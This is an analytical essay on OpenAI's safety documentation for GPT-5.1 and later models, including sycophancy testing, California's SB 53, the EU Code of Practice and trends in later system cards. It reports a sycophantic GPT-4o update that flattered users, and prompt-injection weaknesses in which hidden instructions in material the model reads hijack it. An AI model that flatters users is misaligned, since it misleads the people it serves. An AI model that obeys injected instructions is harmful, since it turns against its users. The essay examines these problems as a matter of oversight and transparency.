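OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to go ahead, which it later called "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it gave too little detail in its release notes.

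OpenAI then promised to communicate proactively about changes to the models in ChatGPT, "subtle" or not. It said its announcements of incremental updates would include "an explanation of known limitations so users can understand the good and the bad".

OpenAI kept the first part of this promise by publishing the addendum on release day, but it kept the second only partly. It names several areas in which the new models did worse and says it is working on some of them, which is the kind of explanation it had promised. But it omits other declines shown in its own table, including the Thinking model's decline on self-harm instructions. The addendum is also written for readers who know what an offline evaluation is, which most ChatGPT users don't.

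In the same post, OpenAI also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to formally considering behavioural problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. There is some evidence of progress. In May emotional reliance was still a research topic outside the release process, and by November it was a standard safety test. OpenAI had also found in May that its trials with live users lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. For GPT-5.1 it used such trials to estimate how often the models responded badly in sensitive conversations, which is more useful for safety than knowing whether people liked the models.

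The addendum has no sycophancy score. In its account of a testing exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI said that it had released its first public sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5 and planned more work. It had promised to run the tests but not to publish the results every time, so the missing score doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, though outsiders can't confirm that it ran the tests.

The commitment on blocking launches is even harder to check. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the model it replaced on emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the result among live users was uncertain and the model resisted jailbreaks better. OpenAI had also promised only to consider such problems, not to stop every launch that has one. OpenAI doesn't explain in the addendum how it weighed these results. For a major deployment, section 5.2 would have required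 the reasoning behind the decision.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025 OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for comparing its models' safety scores on disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explains that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub lets the company share results "on an ongoing basis".

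OpenAI promised only to update its safety evaluations hub "periodically", both on the hub page and in the launch post that Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reproduces. That wording sets no deadline for adding GPT-5.1 or any other model. *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), an Investing.com article produced with the help of AI, reported that updates would coincide with major model updates, but OpenAI's own, weaker wording is the safer guide to what it committed to.

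It is unclear whether GPT-5.1 ever appeared on the hub. An unofficial copy of the page has the launch date but no scores. A third-party guide, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, lists the Production Benchmarks among the hub's tests. This suggests that OpenAI updated the page after May, but the guide doesn't name the models.

An entry for GPT-5.1 would have been useful because the hub included three measures that the addendum lacks: the tests for hallucinations and the instruction hierarchy, and not_overrefuse, which checks that a model complies with harmless requests. The hub could also make up for a missing system card. According to Engadget, it had information on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without a card. Engadget also pointed out the hub's main weakness, which is that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share.

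### Is a short card reasonable for a small update?

When GPT-5.1 came out, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of new AI models, was disappointed that the addendum mostly referred readers back to GPT-5. He still found this understandable at current levels of capability, provided we can be extremely confident that the improvements are marginal.

The argument depends mostly on that condition, but readers can't check it because the addendum gives only the conclusion. OpenAI may well have good grounds for confidence, since it says it tested near-final versions.

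Outside the addendum, The Decoder reproduced general benchmark results that showed GPT-5.1 performing close to GPT-5. On a test of questions that combine text and images, GPT-5.1 scored 85.4% and GPT-5 scored 84.2%. On simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 for an airline (67.0% against 62.6%) and worse for a retailer (77.9% against 81.1%). Mowshowitz judged the two models' published results roughly even, apart from a coding benchmark on which GPT-5.1 had improved.

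These figures make a large jump in general ability unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the Tracked Categories, because none of these tests measures how much a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The exception for coding is also a problem, since coding skill contributes to both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Mowshowitz also argued that a developer has a reason to go back to unnumbered updates if calling a release 5.1 brings demands for a system card and a lot of expensive work, while releasing the same model under a date would not. Users would then find it harder to know when their model had changed. This worry is realistic, because the GPT-4o update that went wrong had no new version number and OpenAI did not proactively announce it.

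This is a good argument against tying documentation to version numbers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should publish less. Whatever OpenAI calls a release, the framework covers any "new or updated deployment", and OpenAI's promise about known limitations covers incremental updates. The effort of testing also doesn't explain the missing scores for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had already run evaluations in both categories, so publishing the results would have taken little extra work. Effort is a better defence in biology, where the addendum mentions no new tests and the safeguards would have applied whatever the results.

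He also pointed to the October update, which changed the Instant model's safety behaviour more than the move to GPT-5.1 did. This shows that a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, but it doesn't address the condition in his first point, because the change was in behaviour, not capability. If anything, it suggests that OpenAI should have documented the October update sooner.

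Another objection to judging each update by its own size is that several small gains can add up to a large one, even if OpenAI describes each of them accurately. The LessWrong post *GPT-5.5 The System Card* argues that OpenAI's frequent releases make every model feel only slightly better than the last, so no single one sets off an alarm. The writer suspects this is deliberate. The evidence for that is thin, but the problem exists whatever OpenAI's motives. Readers can only notice the cumulative gain if OpenAI publishes comparable capability scores along the way. A short table repeating a few of the GPT-5 card's capability tests would have let them compare GPT-5.1 with the August models and with whatever came next, without requiring a full card for every point release.

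## What the law and OpenAI's later practice require for updated models

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, California had passed a law on safety reports for advanced AI models, but it was not yet in force. The European Union's rules did apply, though they mostly concern reports to a regulator. A similar update in 2026 would face both. OpenAI now publishes far more about most of its updates than it did about GPT-5.1.

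### When an update needs a report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, seven weeks after GPT-5.1 came out.

The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an updated model's total includes the operations used to train the model it builds on. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

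Every report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and the developer's website and contact details. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which include OpenAI, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, how involved outside evaluators were, and other steps they took under their published safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

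The Act does not define "substantially modified", so a developer has to decide for itself whether an update needs a report, though a regulator or court could later disagree. The compute threshold doesn't help with that decision, because a frontier model that has had only a trivial update still exceeds it.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it, as OpenAI did, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so they already applied when GPT-5.1 came out. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

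Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a risk assessment document called a model report for each model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It publishes at most a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

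A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need a public summary either. This sensibly saves work on small updates, but the public may learn least about the updates it exempts.

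### OpenAI's own rules for updating its reports

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, sets out how the company applies both sets of rules. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

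For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". It gives three examples: further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

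- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code

These grounds closely follow the Code's exceptions, but OpenAI's wording on capabilities is looser. The Code's condition also covers changes in a model's propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (the tools and access it has). A model that became more likely to deceive people without becoming more capable would meet OpenAI's condition for skipping the update but not the Code's.

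OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations between full assessments to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. Releasing an updated model can prompt these evaluations, but the word "may" leaves OpenAI free to release an update without running them.

California's law doesn't define when a model is "substantially modified," and OpenAI's framework doesn't say when the company considers one to be. The framework's update rules are explicitly for models subject to the EU's Act, so they don't supply a definition for California.

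### How GPT-5.1 would have fared

What follows is hypothetical, since neither California's law nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applied in November 2025.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so outsiders can't confirm that GPT-5.1 is a frontier model under California's law. If it is, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the two successors to GPT-5 were neither new models nor substantially modified ones.

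The addendum would then have needed to serve as a transparency report, alone or together with the GPT-5 card. It might have come close, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments rather than scores, and the addendum's paragraph on the Preparedness Framework roughly summarizes the assessments for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The addendum is weaker on biology, where OpenAI carried over a designation without mentioning a new assessment. OpenAI also doesn't say in the addendum whether outside evaluators took part.

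OpenAI would probably also have added the basic facts on the law's list. A footnote in its *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) gives the company's website, a way to contact support, its usage policies and a link to the supported languages, which closely matches that list.

Under OpenAI's later rules for the EU, the release of GPT-5.1 could have prompted lighter evaluations. The tests OpenAI ran on near-final versions in two categories resemble these. A full update would have depended on whether the changes materially undermined the earlier case for accepting the risks. General benchmarks suggest they did not, although Instant's new reasoning ability and improved coding are reasons to check. To claim that GPT-5.1 was similarly safe or safer, OpenAI would have had to compare its capability scores with those of a reference model, and it may have had none for biology.

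The one-month exception could also have mattered, because GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1. If a six-monthly decision had fallen due on GPT-5.1's release day, a firm plan to release GPT-5.2 would have let OpenAI skip the update. The resulting gap should be short, because the more capable model needs its own report.

The Code did apply to GPT-5.1, but it is not public whether OpenAI updated its report to the AI Office. California's law and the Code also focus mainly on extreme harm, for which the addendum gives no scores. OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither set of rules would clearly have required the addendum's results on harassment, emotional reliance or self-harm.

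### What OpenAI published after GPT-5.1

OpenAI used several formats for its next safety documents. A list of its safety publications archived by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' online documents, shows that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released later in November 2025, had its own system card. GPT-5.2 had an "update" to the GPT-5 card in December, and GPT-5.2-Codex had an addendum to the GPT-5.2 card. For GPT-5.2's safety mitigations, OpenAI referred readers to both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, although the GPT-5.1 card was an addendum that itself referred back to the GPT-5 card.

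By mid-2026 capability results were normal even for updates. The table compares the GPT-5.1 addendum with three later documents.

| Models and date | Form of document | Main baseline | Capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking, November 2025 | Four-page addendum | GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | Conclusions without scores |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Its own card | GPT-5.3 Instant | Biology and cybersecurity tests |
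| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Separate update document | June update of GPT-5.5 Instant | Section on each Tracked Category |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Appendix to another model's card | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Tests in all three Tracked Categories |

GPT-5.5 Instant shows why testing fast models matters. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Users get it at a low reasoning setting, but OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests at a much higher one to find the model's maximum capability. At that setting it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI might have missed this capability if it had tested the model only as deployed.

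The August update created a different problem, because it left two versions each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in use at once. ChatGPT's ordinary chats got the new versions, while Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and ChatGPT Work kept the July ones. In the document, OpenAI labels the versions by month and treats them all as High in biology and cybersecurity. It measured everyday safety at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capability at the highest.

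In the appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it did not need to test GPT-6 Luna for the Critical biological threshold because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High threshold. It did test GPT-6 Sol, which did not cross the indicative Critical thresholds. GPT-6 Sol passed two of the four indicative thresholds for High, including the one for virology troubleshooting, where it scored 50.6% against a threshold of 31%. OpenAI also reports that its Safety Advisory Group found enough evidence to recommend treating both GPT-6 models as below Critical in cybersecurity. A one-sentence explanation like the one for Luna, with a small table of scores, would have answered much of the criticism of the GPT-5.1 addendum.

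Zvi Mowshowitz was still unimpressed with OpenAI's standards in the summer, calling the main GPT-5.6 card "a light read" in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* and saying it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards.

### What later cards revealed about GPT-5.1

Some later cards include results for GPT-5.1 that the addendum left out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, has scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.649 when the attacks came through connected apps and 0.423 when they came through search and function calls. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.971 and 0.568. These scores show a serious weakness in GPT-5.1 that readers could not have learned about from the addendum, though the table has no score for GPT-5 and so doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor.

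The same card includes results on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. After OpenAI adjusted for answer length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.9. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher, 64.2 against 63.1, but its answers were about 45% longer. Whether its health answers got worse therefore depends on how much weight one gives to length.

### Small declines and changing baselines

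Unlike the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI's later documents also identify which changes in safety scores are statistically significant. This helps readers ignore noise, but it can hide a gradual decline when each model is compared only with its immediate predecessor.

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, the failure rate on sexual content involving minors rises from 7.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 15.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested only the last increase for statistical significance and did not flag it, so it describes GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor in this category, even though the failure rate had more than doubled over three releases. The figures come from one table, so changes to the test between documents can't explain the trend, but chance may account for part of it.

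Some of the test sets may also be very small. In the August update, every extremism score matches a whole number of successes out of 53 conversations, as do the four extremism scores in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. If the set is that small, GPT-5.6 Sol's decline from 0.943 to 0.906 is a difference of two conversations. OpenAI is right to give this decline little weight, but a real decline could go undetected with a set this small.

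OpenAI chose a better baseline in August than it had for GPT-5.1. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol mainly with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model people were using. Sol's failure rate on simulated conversations about self-harm was 9.9%, compared with 3.3% for the June update and 16.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant. A comparison with the original alone would have shown an improvement. OpenAI reported the rise from the June update as a statistically significant regression. It added that it had seen no increase in bad responses among live users but, as with GPT-5.1, gave no figures for this.

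OpenAI had been more specific in July. Before releasing the first version of GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed past conversations with the new model, the method Williams and colleagues had tested, and published forecast rates. For example, it expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Readers can weigh a figure like this and check it after release, which they could not do with the phrase "slightly better" in the GPT-5.1 addendum.

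### Appendices, change logs and the Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI now publishes these documents on its Deployment Safety Hub, which is separate from the Safety Evaluations Hub launched in May 2025. OpenAI updates some cards after publication and records the main changes in a dated log.

The log of the GPT-6 Astra card records several changes in the month after OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On 22 September, it corrected the health scores, which a misconfigured test had affected, and added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A week later, it added another appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents powered by Astra.

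Without the log, readers would have no easy way to know that the health scores had changed. But the entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers need a saved copy to see the size of the correction. Outside archives are of limited help. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a revision to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card in early September, but the changes it describes were to the page's navigation links.

Appendices keep related models together and save OpenAI from repeating descriptions of tests, but they make a single model harder to look up. Someone who wants to assess GPT-6 Luna has to know that its first safety results are in section 11 of the card for Astra. The main text of that card describes most of the tests, and OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for details of the safeguards. The appendix's table of biology tests for the High threshold also omits GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, which readers need in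 order to check OpenAI's reason for not testing Luna further.

Luna changed twice more in October. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) documented an update to both models on 7 October, with sections on safety, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment. On 29 October OpenAI published an update to Luna alone, titled "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card", although it had introduced Luna in an appendix to Astra's card. The dates in the titles at least show which version each document covers.

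An addendum to a system card can cover a major change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers Terra Critical in cybersecurity and kept the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI had treated the previous Terra model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as only High. The format still makes sense because Astra's safeguards already existed.

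### Updates that came without a document

The clearest gap in OpenAI's 2026 record is between GPT-5.5 Instant's card in May and the August update. OpenAI changed the model in May and again in June, and both versions appear as columns in the August document's tables. OpenAI links the June version to ChatGPT's release notes, not to a system card, and provides no link for the May version.

On sexual content involving minors, the original model's failure rate was 17.1% in the August tables. The May update cut it to 0.9%, and the June update raised it to 6.1%. Mowshowitz had worried about unnumbered updates like these, and they show why the undefined phrase in California's law matters. Despite these changes, OpenAI could reasonably argue that neither update was a substantial modification, because the law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

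It is less clear what OpenAI published for GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released around the end of September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* quotes several of OpenAI's safety results, including a drop in the failure rate on a computer-use stress test from 17.4% to 4.3%, but does not mention a card. The change log of the Astra card, which runs to 29 September, has no entry for the model. OpenAI may have published a separate document. The model improved enough to need one, since it more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on a test of scientific work.

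The other releases known from October and November all have documents. Besides the Luna and Terra addenda, OpenAI published *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a card for its security model, on 5 November and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The GPT-6.2 card has separate sections on the High and Critical thresholds in biology. A list of recent publications on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also includes an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 and a card for GPT-Live-1.1. But the page lists only documents, so an update released without one would not appear there.
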